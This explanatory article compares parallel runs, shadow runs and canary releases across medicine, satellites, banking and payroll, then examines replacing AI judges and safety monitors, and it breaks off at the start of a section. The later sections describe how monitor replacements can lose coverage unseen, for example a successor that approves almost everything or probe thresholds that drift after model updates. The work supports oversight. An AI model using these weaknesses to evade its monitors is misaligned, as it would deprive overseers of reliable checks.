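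Nobody seems to know how many people are on two drugs because of an unfinished switch. Taking several antipsychotics at once is common. *Real-world antipsychotic prescribing pathways and treatment modifications in schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, a 2026 study from the United Arab Emirates, cites a global estimate of about a third of patients. In the Emirati records, adding a drug accounted for 52% of treatment changes and switching for only 19%. Many of those additions were presumably deliberate, but it is hard to tell from prescription records. *Ascertaining antidepressant treatment episodes from specialist mental healthcare record text fields*, a British study from November 2026, put overlapping prescriptions into a single category, "cross-tapering/co-prescribing".

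Returning to one drug later carries its own risk. *Polypharmacy Management of Antipsychotics in Patients with Schizophrenia* describes an American trial that randomly assigned 127 patients on two antipsychotics either to continue with both or to give up one within a month. Over six months, 31% of those who gave one up left their assigned treatment, compared with 14% of those who kept both. Most patients managed on a single drug, but keeping both will usually seem safer to a doctor who takes over a patient whose cross-taper was never finished.

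## How do engineers run an old and a new system in parallel?

Engineers who run two systems in parallel can usually keep their outputs separate, whereas a doctor halfway through a cross-taper can't see what each drug would do alone because both are in the same patient. How much the engineers learn from comparing the outputs depends largely on which system's output is used during the overlap.

### Four ways to bring in a new system

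During a parallel run, operators usually act on the old system's output and compare the new system's output with it. They can also use both, for instance by always following the more cautious answer. If nobody acts on the new system's output, engineers call it shadow running.

In a canary release, engineers send a small share of live work, perhaps 1%, to the new system and act on its results. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

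| Method | Whose output counts | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Usually the old system's, sometimes both | Where the two differ on the same cases |
| Shadow running | Only the old system's | Where the two differ, but not what happens when people act on the new output |
| Canary release | The new system's for a small share of the work, the old one's for the rest | How the new system does in real use, but with only one answer per case |
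| Direct cutover | Only the new system's | Whatever goes wrong after the change |

Suppose a bank is replacing its filter for fraudulent card payments. In a shadow run, the old and new filters both assess every payment, but only the old one can block any. The bank gets a complete list of their disagreements without customers noticing. But because customers don't phone to complain about payments that only the new filter would have blocked, the bank doesn't find out whether its call centre could handle those complaints.

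A canary release would show that. But each payment now goes through only one filter, so if the new filter blocks more, it may have received more suspicious payments. A small share of payments also tends to miss rare faults. If 1,000 payments pass through the new filter without a fault, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true fault rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A fault that affects one payment in 10,000 would have a 90% chance of not showing up. A cautious bank would therefore start with a shadow run, then send a small share of live payments through the new filter, and then raise that share.

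### Two satellites, 30 seconds apart

Since the early 1990s, a series of satellites has measured the height of the sea along the same tracks. Each carries a radar altimeter, which sends pulses down to the water and times the echoes. Operators of other sea-level missions calibrate their data against one satellite in the series, currently Sentinel-6 Michael Freilich, launched in 2020. Its successor, Sentinel-6B, was launched in November 2025.

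Replacing the reference satellite is risky because each instrument has its own small errors. Global sea level rises by roughly 4 mm a year. If the new satellite read 5 mm lower than the old one and nobody noticed, the record from the handover onward would understate the total rise by more than a year's worth.

The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), an international programme that sets standards for climate measurements, calls for old and new instruments to run in parallel. Its 2024 principles, given in *About Essential Climate Variables*, say the overlap should last for "a period adequate to determine inter-instrument biases" and keep the record consistent. In its older principles, GCOS applied this standard only to satellites and asked other observing systems only for "a suitable period of overlap". The 2024 principles extend the standard to every kind of instrument, although they use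 "should" rather than "shall".

The rule names no number of months, because the time needed depends on how noisy the comparison is. If single comparisons scatter with a standard deviation σ, the average of *n* independent comparisons has a standard error of

σ / √n

With a scatter of 30 mm, 10,000 independent comparisons would determine the average difference to within about 0.3 mm. Satellites take measurements quickly, but neighbouring measurements share the same weather and orbit errors, so the number of independent comparisons grows much more slowly than the number of measurements. Drift is another reason to wait, because a week of data can't reveal that one instrument is drifting by a millimetre a year.

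The satellite Sentinel-6B reached its place 30 seconds behind its predecessor on 16 December 2025. EUMETSAT, Europe's weather satellite agency and a partner in the mission, announced in *Copernicus Sentinel-6B delivers first altimeter images and reaches final orbit* (2025) that the two would fly in tandem for about ten months, to calibrate them against each other to within a fraction of a millimetre. By May 2026, WMO's *Satellite* database entry for Sentinel-6B put the end of the overlap no earlier than October 2026 and possibly as late as January 2027.

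The new satellite's data became available to all users on 30 October 2026, according to EUMETSAT's *Sentinel-6B to track rising seas, predict storms and aid forecasts* (2026). NASA JPL's *NASA, European Sea Level Satellite Prepped for New Role* (2026) reports that Sentinel-6B had by then passed its checks and would become the reference in January. In mid-November, eleven months into the tandem flight, the older satellite was still the reference and flying 30 seconds ahead of Sentinel-6B.

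### What the tandem flight found

In early results presented at a June meeting of the Sentinel-6 Validation Team (2026), a group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found that the new satellite read 0.5 cm lower than the old one on average, with a standard deviation of 3.0 cm. Scientists can subtract a known and steady difference from the data, so the precision target of a fraction of a millimetre applies to how well they know the difference, not to its size.

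An unsteady difference between the old and new instruments is harder to deal with. Each satellite also carries a radiometer, which measures water vapour so that researchers can correct for how much it slows the radar pulses. Researchers working with NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, found large jumps and a drift in two of the new radiometer's channels, compared with the old satellite, from 29 January 2026. At the same meeting, another group from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported excellent agreement between the two radiometers. The NOAA finding applies to the data that agencies release soonest, so the two groups may have looked at different versions of the data.

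A disagreement between two instruments doesn't show which one has changed. The NOAA group therefore checked both against the Amazon rainforest and the coldest parts of the ocean, whose microwave emissions are well known. It also checked them against weather models and instruments on three other satellites.

The close average agreement also hid a weakness near land. Over the open ocean, the vapour corrections from the two satellites differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 cm on average. Each satellite has an additional high-resolution radiometer meant to improve the correction near coasts. On the old satellite, it does so between 5 and 20 km from land, but a group from the University of Porto found that using it on the new satellite made the correction worse. The typical difference between the correction and a weather model rose from 2.0 to 3.1 cm.

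The old satellite also has errors. At Harvest, a site off California where buoys and a tide gauge give the true sea level, it reads 17 mm too high, give or take 3 mm, over 131 passes. The new satellite reads 4 mm too high, give or take 13 mm, but over only five. A researcher who treated the old satellite as the truth might have adjusted the new one in the wrong direction.

Both altimeters showed about the same unusually large error on southbound passes at Gavdos, a Greek island with a device that returns the radar signal. The cause may be the site rather than the satellites. But two instruments of identical design can easily share a fault, and comparing them with each other will never reveal it.

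The long overlap also allowed an experiment. For one cycle of about ten days, operators had the new satellite send 2,000 pulses a second, while the old one kept sending the usual 9,000. Because both flew over nearly the same sea, researchers could isolate the effect of the pulse rate, which had differed between earlier generations of satellites. An earlier pair, Sentinel-3A and 3B, flew in tandem for only a few cycles, and one group described what it could learn about calibration from that flight as indicative but limited.

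### Two capital ratios, one of which counts

Banks must hold enough capital to absorb losses. Regulators measure this by dividing a bank's capital by its risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan for more than a safe one. Large American banks can estimate those risks with their own models under rules known as the advanced approaches. A bank benefits from a model that makes its assets look safe. If it has $10 billion of capital and the standard formula gives $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, its ratio is 10%. If its own models give $80 billion for the same assets, the ratio is 12.5%.

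American regulators therefore require a parallel run. The rule for national banks is section 3.121 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Qualification process*). The bank first writes an implementation plan that reviews the bank's shortcomings and sets measurable milestones. Its board must approve the plan, and the bank must send it to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), at least 60 days before the parallel run starts, unless the OCC waives the notice.

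The parallel run must last at least four consecutive quarters, and the bank must meet the qualification requirements throughout, to the OCC's satisfaction. During the run, the bank reports its ratios every quarter, but the standard formula alone determines the minimum capital it must hold. The models count toward that minimum only after the OCC has found that the bank fully complies, has completed a satisfactory run and can keep complying. The OCC then sets the date when the models begin to count.

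The rule doesn't specify how closely the two ratios must agree. A threshold would be hard to choose because the methods are supposed to differ and nobody knows the right amount of capital until a crisis comes. A year in which both ratios look healthy is therefore weak evidence that the models are right. It does show whether the bank can gather the data, run the models and report on time every quarter, while a mistake can't yet lower its capital requirement.

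The standard formula stays in use even after approval. OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) explains that the current rules require the largest banks to calculate their requirements under both frameworks and comply with the stricter one. In the example above, the 10% ratio would still determine compliance. This protects against a model that underestimates risk, but the bank has to maintain two systems indefinitely.

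On 19 March 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a single new framework for the largest banks, which would end the double calculation. According to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the proposal would eliminate the advanced approaches and stop applying the standard formula to those banks.

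The OCC bulletin doesn't mention the parallel run, but section 3.121 exists to admit banks to the advanced approaches, so it would have no purpose without them. *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December to expect a final Fed vote by the end of the year. Until the agencies adopt a final rule, the parallel-run requirement stands.

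### A shadow model that has to earn promotion

Engineers can program the decision to switch as a rule. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system for running AI agents on small computers in homes, laboratories and factories. Many of these agents depend on a trained model, such as one that flags unusual sensor readings, and users replace these models more often than they rewrite the agents.

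Wactorz labels one version of each model "active" and uses its output. It labels a version on trial "shadow" and gives it the same inputs, but nobody acts on its output. Human operators provide the right answers for some of the inputs. Wactorz scores both versions against those answers and reports how many real problems each one caught, how many false alarms it raised per day and how quickly it detected trouble. It also tests whether the difference between the versions could be due to chance.

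A promotion policy specifies the metric on which the shadow version must outperform the current one before taking over, the margin required, and the minimum number of days and labelled inputs. For example, an owner might require recall at least two points higher over at least 14 days and 500 labelled inputs. The switch can then happen automatically or after a person confirms it, and the system records who moved each label and why.

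The minimum number of days and the minimum number of inputs guard against different mistakes. A factory might produce 500 labelled readings in an afternoon, all from one shift and one batch of material. Two weeks would cover more conditions but might yield only a handful of labels.

Even 500 labelled readings can be too few if faults are rare. If 1% of readings show a fault, 500 will contain about five, which is not nearly enough to compare two detection rates. An operator needs roughly 200 faults for each version to distinguish one that catches 90% of faults from one that catches 80%, or somewhat fewer if both versions judge the same faults. At a 1% fault rate, that means labelling up to 20,000 readings. A sensible policy would therefore also set a minimum number of labelled faults.

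Wactorz is a design, and there is no evidence yet that its promotion rule picks better models. Kasnesis and colleagues demonstrate other parts of the system in a single recorded run and report no systematic measurements. They also allow software to detect that the readings have changed, train a new version, and promote it without a person's involvement if the policy permits. In that case, if the metric were badly chosen, the software would keep promoting the wrong models until somebody checked.

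### Phoenix and TSB

Two changeovers went badly enough to prompt official inquiries. Both lacked an overlap that could have caught the failures in time, but neither inquiry treated the changeover method as the main cause.

The Canadian government replaced its decades-old pay system with Phoenix in two waves, in February and April 2016. Phoenix took over the pay of about 290,000 public servants. Many of them were paid too much, too little or nothing, and by June 2017 more than 150,000 were waiting for pay problems to be corrected.

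In *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the Auditor General of Canada criticised the responsible ministry for cancelling a planned single-department pilot in 2015 and then launching Phoenix without fully testing it. Launching in two waves was hardly a substitute for a pilot, because the eight weeks between them were too short to discover, understand and repair faults in a payroll.

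However, the Auditor General mostly criticized the management. When IBM, the contractor, estimated a cost far above the approved budget, the executives in charge removed or postponed functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, and no independent body could stop them. The government had also cut about 1,200 pay adviser positions and moved much of the work to a new centre with fewer than half as many staff. In a separate 2017 review, the consultants Goss Gilroy faulted the government for treating a large change in how people worked as mainly a software project.

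A parallel run would have suited a payroll well, since the two systems' payslips for the same person and fortnight should match to the cent. It would have exposed many of the errors before anyone went unpaid. It could not have supplied the missing functions, and people would have had to enter every promotion and shift change twice, just as the government was letting those people go. Their departure also meant the government could not go back to the old software, which was of little use without the advisers who knew how to run it.

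TSB, a British bank formerly part of Lloyds Banking Group, still rented its computer systems from Lloyds after the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved about five million customers to a new platform built by SABIS, Sabadell's technology company. The customers' data arrived intact, but the platform failed immediately. People couldn't log in or make payments, and some branches had problems too. TSB repaired the new platform while customers were using it and did not return to normal until December.

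The law firm Slaughter and May reviewed the failure for TSB's board and published its report in 2019. It called the migration a "predominantly single event" because a few services had moved earlier but most customers moved together. The firm put part of the blame on this method of changeover and criticised the board for not properly weighing its risks. It also found that neither the platform nor SABIS had been ready. The platform ran from two data centres, but engineers had run important performance tests in only one.

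In 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB a total of £48.65 million for poor control of the programme and of the risks of relying on SABIS, not for choosing to migrate over a single weekend.

A shadow run might not have prevented TSB's failures. Comparing account balances on the two platforms would have confirmed that the data was correct, but the failures came when customers arrived in large numbers. A canary release, starting with a few thousand customers and growing in steps, would have had a better chance of revealing them, provided the steps became large enough to strain the platform before everyone depended on it.

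### What the overlap costs

The most obvious drawback of a parallel run is that two systems do the work of one. For software, this may mean little more than a doubled computing bill. The two Sentinel satellites lose coverage, because the second adds almost none while both measure the same line of sea. Once the tandem phase ends, the older satellite will move to an orbit that fills the gaps between its successor's tracks, and together they will give a more detailed picture. Every additional month of comparison delays that move.

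Reconciling disagreements often costs more than running the second system. At the June meeting on Sentinel-6B, most of the 22 presentations were about differences between the satellites or ways to measure those differences. Suppose a business runs two systems on the same 10,000 cases a day and they disagree on 2% of them. At five minutes each, the 200 disagreements would take about 17 hours of staff time every day. An operator without enough staff for that has to examine a sample, because the operator learns nothing from the second system if no one examines the disagreements.

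Staff also have to work with both systems. If they enter data by hand, they may have to enter it twice, often while learning the new system and answering questions about it. The extra work creates pressure to end the overlap early. It can also make the comparison less reliable, because tired staff enter data differently in the two systems, causing disagreements that neither system produced.

### What makes a parallel run informative

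Both systems need the same inputs. Even a 30-second gap between the satellites matters at sea because most waves pass in less time, so some of the scatter between their measurements comes from changes in the water. Computer systems can be given exactly the same inputs. Two AI overseers could read identical records of an agent's actions, but the operator has to arrange this deliberately. If the new system gets cleaner data or an extra field, the comparison will reflect differences in the data as well as differences between the systems.

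The two systems must also produce their outputs independently. *Poodle* (Strassenburg, Glavic and Rabl, 2026) describes software that replaces a large language model with a smaller, cheaper one for a repetitive task, such as sorting product reviews into positive and negative. It records the large model's answers and trains the small model on them. In tests, the small model was up to 7.5 times as fast and about as accurate. But because the small model learned from the large one's answers, agreement between them mostly shows that the training worked. If the large model always misread sarcasm, the small one would have learned to misread it too, and the two would agree on sarcastic reviews even though both were wrong.

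Engineers need a reference outside both systems to settle disagreements, such as the buoys and tide gauges for the satellites or the operators' labels in Wactorz. The reference also has to cover some cases where the systems agree. If operators label only the readings that at least one version has flagged, the score will never include a fault that both miss. Without a reference, as with bank capital, a parallel run can still show that the new system works reliably, but not that its answers are better.

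Engineers should set the exit test before the run begins. People who have spent a year and a large budget on a new system will be tempted to accept whatever result they get, particularly if the deadline has passed. Wactorz limits this temptation by fixing the numbers in advance, and the bank rule by giving the decision to a regulator with no stake in the model. However, the bank rule leaves the regulator to judge what is satisfactory, and Wactorz sets only minimums, with no point at which to give up on a shadow version that never wins by the required margin. The test therefore also needs an end date, similar to Freudenreich's three-month limit for switching antipsychotics.

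Finally, the operator needs to keep a working way to return to the old system. When Wactorz moves an agent from one computer to another, the first computer keeps its copy until the second confirms that the agent has started. If no confirmation comes, the agent restarts on the first computer. For a larger system, the operator has to keep the old system's data up to date after the switch, keep its contracts in force, and keep employing the people who can run it.

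## What changes in the verdicts when an AI judge is replaced?

When two AI judges give exactly the same case different scores, the difference comes from the judges or the software around them. The new judge may be more capable, have different biases or fail on different cases, or the software may parse its answers differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the evaluator-replacement ambiguity.

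Yang and colleagues followed two upgrade paths, one from small to large models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family and the other through successive releases of the Chinese model MiniMax M2. In most of the tests, the judges chose the better of two answers, and the researchers checked their choices against human ones. Only two of the 18 tests between neighbouring models showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both for the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. No MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before.

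Two judges that each choose correctly 85% of the time could still disagree on up to 30% of cases. Judges can also be swayed by the order of the answers, which shouldn't matter. MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32%. Anyone comparing an old judge with a new one has to show both of them the answers in the same order, or some of the apparent difference between the judges will come from the order.

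### Three things that can move

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, give a more precise account of what can change. They treat a judge as a function that turns a case into a score:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here *z* stands for the judge's assessments of a case on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights *w* determine how much each criterion counts, *b* is a fixed offset, and *g* converts the total into a number on the scale. A new model can change any of these. Suppose the old judge gave three research proposals 7, 6 and 4:

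| What moves | New scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The zero point (*b*) | 6, 5, 3 | Recalibrate: correct for the shift |
| The order of cases (*w*) | 5, 7, 4 | Rescore past cases with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| The ability to tell cases apart (*g*) | 6, 6, 6 | Withhold the new judge |

Recalibration can correct only a shift in the zero point. If the new judge weights the criteria differently, two proposals with the same old score can get different new ones, so no formula applied to the old scores can recover the new order. If the new judge gives every case a 6, recalibration can't help because the scores no longer distinguish between cases. An operator who looks only at the average score can't tell these three problems apart.

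### Three replacements

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They used three pairs of open-weight models, running downloaded copies that no company could alter during the study. The models judged 348 proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had already scored soundness and identified flaws. The researchers fixed the prompts and the analysis in writing before each stage. The project, including later tests on commercial models, took 14,882 calls to the judges.

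Forty-eight of the proposals formed an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases with known answers for comparing overseers. Twelve were clean, 12 were clearly flawed, and 24 were ordinary. The table gives shifts in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Separation is the difference between the average scores of the clean and flawed anchors, also in standard deviations.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on the larger pool | Top 30% that changed | Separation |
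|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 0.73 to 0.24 |

Two of the three new judges were more lenient on average, which refutes the general rule. The Gemma result is uncertain because the shift on the larger pool could be zero.

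Gemma's average score changed little between versions, but its scores for weak and strong proposals moved in opposite directions. Compared with its predecessor, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. It agreed with the human reviewers' soundness scores better than any of the other five judges (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.29 to 0.35). Much of the reordering was therefore probably an improvement, but an operator who treated the old judge's ranking as correct would have counted it as error and rejected Gemma 4.

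Some of the turnover in the top 30% would have happened without a new model, because a judge can score the same proposal differently each time. When each judge scored the pool a second time, old Qwen changed 24% of its selection and new Qwen changed 29%. Zhang and Yang estimate that changing versions added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

These estimates don't fit the table well. When added to the ordinary variation, they imply total turnover of about 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral, but the table shows 39% and 59%. The Mistral figure in particular may depend on how the software breaks ties, because the new judge gave almost every proposal the same score.

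### The judge that stopped measuring

For the larger pool, 93% of Mistral Small 3.2's scores were identical. The software could read its answers, which were of ordinary length and gave reasons specific to each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it distinguished flawed from clean proposals better than its predecessor did. But its criticism of a proposal hardly affected the score it gave.

A person who spot-checked the written reasons would have found nothing wrong. The collapse toward a single score also depended on the wording of the instructions. With the same rubric reworded, the new judge gave its most common score to 50% to 73% of the anchors, down from about 90%, though its scores still varied much less than the old judge's. On 48 pieces of code, the new judge was more lenient than the old one but could still tell good code from bad. An operator therefore has to test a replacement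 on the task and prompt it will use.

### Would the same information bring the judges together?

Zhang and Yang tested whether newer judges differ from older ones because they know more about the subject. They gave both judges in the Qwen and Gemma pairs the same short packet of neutral facts about each of 128 proposals, which should have closed the gap if knowledge explained it. The gap shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, a change not distinguishable from zero.

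Placebo packets, which contained general statements about the research field but no information about the proposal, shrank the gap by 0.17 for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma, although only the Qwen effect was statistically significant. The real packets' small effect seems to have come from adding a packet of any kind.

This is good evidence against a simple difference in background knowledge, but the packets left out most of what mattered for the score. By design they contained no criticism, and they matched only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found. The researchers also tried short lists of defects, which matched 29% of the flaws and narrowed the gap for Qwen but hardly changed it for Gemma. A repeat with Mistral found no effect, but it covered only 33 proposals, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Nobody has yet given both judges a full expert account of each proposal's flaws.

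In one control, the researchers attached a defect list from a different proposal to clean proposals. Old Qwen lowered its scores by 0.95 points on average and new Qwen by 0.30, so the upgrade had made the judge less easily swayed by official-looking but irrelevant text. An overseer often reads material written by the agent it oversees, so a successor that was more easily swayed could be a much worse overseer even if its average score were unchanged.

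The written reasons suggest that the old and new judges often disagreed about substance. Another AI model compared their reasons for each proposal. Where the score had moved by at least a point, it classed the two assessments as essentially the same in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral, and as different in the rest. No human checked these classifications, so the percentages are rough.

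### The anchor audit

The study's practical proposal is to run an audit of about 200 calls before the new judge scores anything important. For example, having each judge score 48 anchors twice would take 192 calls.

In the audit, the operator first checks for the worst failure. If more than half of the new judge's scores fall on one value, or if its separation is below 0.30, the operator should not deploy it. The operator then compares the old and new judges' rankings. If the judges agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a second pass, the ranking has changed, and the operator should rescore past cases or keep the old judge. If the ranking has not changed but more than 10% of the anchors have crossed the pass mark, the operator should use the anchors to fit a correction.

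Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so they tested the thresholds on two more pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had named as its reviewer in Auto-review. GPT-5.5 still separated clean from flawed proposals well, but 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark. DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its "flash" model, and 16.7% crossed. The audit's recommendation in both cases was recalibration.

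However, these tests used only the thresholds for separation and the pass mark. The GPT pair would have failed the ranking test. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed with each other at 0.85, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, but each agreed with itself at about 0.9. All three open-weight pairs also fail, even Qwen, whose change the researchers class mainly as a shift of the zero point. With enough cases, almost any real change of model might fail this test, so an operator needs to decide in advance how much reordering is acceptable.

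Anchor scores can also give a wrong estimate of a shift's size. When both GPT models scored 220 further proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of the proposals crossed the pass mark. A correction fitted on the anchors reduced that to 19%. For Gemma, a straight-line correction fitted to 24 of the anchors increased the average gap on other proposals from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. Old Gemma had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, a range too narrow to show how its scores related to the new ones elsewhere on the scale.

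The mix of anchors matters as much as their number. About 24 were enough to reproduce the diagnosis for a working judge, provided they included both clean and flawed cases. But 62% of random draws of eight anchors couldn't support a comparison between the two. Random selection would work even less well for a monitor, because nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless.

### Essay marks before and after an upgrade

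Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured version changes on a more familiar scale. Twelve AI judges marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has a maximum score of 1,000. The panel included five pairs of older and newer models:

| Replacement | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
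| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and again they went in both directions. At a school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, scores would have fallen by 13% of the scale even if the pupils wrote equally well in both.

Choosing a judge by its correlation with human marks, as is usual, would not have revealed how much the judges differed in strictness. Every judge's correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the average marks of the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. A constant difference in marks does not affect correlation. For example, subtracting 200 points from every mark a judge gave would not change its correlation.

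Sunkavalli also tested a simple alarm, in which the old and new versions mark the same 20 essays and a standard statistical test compares the pairs of marks. In repeated samples from the study's data, the alarm detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth, the 19-point shift, needed about 100 essays. If the difference between two versions' marks has a standard deviation of 50 points across essays, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 points, which is too large to detect a 19-point shift reliably. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5 points.

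Calibration, which corrected each judge's average, removed the average shift but left most of the disagreement about individual essays. The judges' typical error against the human marks fell from 191 points without calibration to 167 with 10 anchor essays and 160 with 100. Extra anchors soon stopped helping because the remaining errors differed from essay to essay.

Calibrating a judge can reduce its total errors but make one kind more common, which matters for overseers that block or allow actions. With Nova Lite as the judge and a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human mark but failed on the judge's, and 1% did the opposite. Calibration on 100 essays cut the wrongful fails to 10% but raised the wrongful passes to 16%. Total errors fell by more than half, which is a good trade for an exam. But if a correction raised a monitor's misses from 1% to 16%, most operators would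 refuse it, however many false alarms it removed.

These marks come from online practice platforms and are an imperfect standard. Sunkavalli added the tests of calibration and the alarm after the original study plan. The provider also closed access to Sonnet 4, the old judge, after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones. Any comparison of old and new overseers could face this problem, so an operator who wants to compare two versions should run the old one on the anchor set while it is still available and save the results.

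### Working with few human labels

Known answers are expensive because people have to produce them. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint used a small number of human judgments to choose a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers customer-service questions. The judge that assessed the candidates' answers stayed the same, but the method could also measure a new overseer.

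Three people first marked a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. On Verint's own test questions, the judge passed 37 of 40 correct answers and 5 of 14 incorrect ones. Those five would be misses for an overseer. The method adds one imaginary case to each of the four possible outcomes so that small samples don't produce estimates of exactly 0% or 100%. This gives estimated pass rates of 38/42 (90.5%) for correct answers and 6/16 (37.5%) for incorrect ones.

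Bayes' theorem turns these rates into the chance that an answer is correct:

after a pass: 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375) = 71%

after a fail: 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.625) = 13%

A candidate that earns ten more passes per 100 answers than the old model therefore gets credit for about six more correct answers. Repeating the calculation with many plausible error rates gives a range for the result. Qwen3-32B came out 9.8 percentage points better than Claude 3 Haiku, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2, and Verint chose it as the main replacement. Nova Lite came out only 0.7 points better, with an interval that extended below zero, so Verint dropped it.

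The formula assumes that each answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before the judge sees it, which pulls every estimate towards 50%. With the error rates above, a true difference of 10 points between two models would produce about five extra passes per 100 answers, which the formula would turn into an estimated difference of only three points. Verint was looking for improvement, so this bias made its estimates cautious. The bias would matter more to an operator checking an overseer for lost coverage, who could mistake a serious loss for a small one.

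Still, the method's intervals reflect the uncertainty of a small sample. With only 14 incorrect answers, the 90% interval for the judge's miss rate ran from 19% to 58%, and labelling hundreds more correct answers would not have narrowed it. An operator calibrating a monitor would likewise need many labelled harmful actions. The operator would also need new ones as agents changed, because Casey and colleagues only assume that the judge's error rates are the same for every model it assesses.

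### Do monitors change in the same way?

Nearly all this evidence is about judges of essays, proposals and answers. No published study seems to have replaced the language model in a monitor of agent actions and compared the old and new verdicts case by case. Anthropic's comparison of the old and revised auto-mode classifiers comes closest, but the main change was to the information the classifier received.

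The same kinds of change could occur in a monitor, but some would be harder to see. In OpenAI's snapshot of Auto-review, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, so a broken successor that approved everything would have agreed with it 99% of the time. Checking whether a monitor gives the same verdict on more than half of requests would be useless on live traffic, because a healthy monitor does that too. The failure would show only on an anchor set with many harmful actions.

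There are better tests of a simpler monitor called an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and flags a prompt if its score reaches a threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst case, the share flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so a service with 10,000 harmless prompts a day would have gone from about 100 false alarms to about 1,500.

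The probe's ranking of prompts barely changed. The chance that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one moved by less than 0.006 in all 18 main comparisons. Yet the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by at least half in one. This resembles a shift in the zero point of the scores. To correct it, Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them. This brought the average false-alarm rate back close to its target in the nine comparisons where they report the test. The reset needs no new labels, but measuring how many attacks the probe now misses requires labelled harmful prompts.

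Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found more damage to the ranking. Compressing a model so that it needs less computing power caused a large drop in probe performance in about 2% of tests, while fine-tuning, which means further training for a particular purpose, caused one in 43% to 54%. Probes for private information were damaged most and probes for refusals least. A mathematical map between the old and new models' internal activity repaired all 111 damaged cases in the repair test. But Shire and Kim found that one version of this repair left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 every time they tried it, so an operator would have to check the threshold as well as the ranking.

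For monitors that are language models, the evidence is more indirect. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 cases, with a harmless counterpart for each case of misbehaviour. Performance varied widely, and models with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms. The benchmark compares different models rather than successive versions, but a paired collection like this could serve as an anchor set for a handover.

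Developers of other safety filters already compare versions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a finding that scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, changed enough over time to alter the ranking of the models it assessed. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports results on the same 300 scenarios for five releases of a system that intercepts agents' actions. Most of the improvement came from adding rules and removing a faulty cap that prevented serious risks from being rated above medium. The latest release reached 97% accuracy with four optional rules included for compatibility with the benchmark, and 95% without them. An anchor set becomes less informative once developers start adapting the overseer to it.

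*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a fixed rule for accepting new versions of a production filter. A new version must score at least 95 out of 100 on the newest threat, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, and lose no more than five points on any earlier threat. Checking each threat separately prevents a gain on one from hiding a loss on another. But the rule measures each loss against the previous version, so four successive replacements could each lose five points on the same old threat and still pass. Also comparing each new version with the best past result would prevent this.

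## How much more do two overseers catch than one?

While an old and a new overseer can both block actions, a harmful action gets through only if both miss it. Their joint coverage is therefore

joint coverage = 1 − P(both miss)

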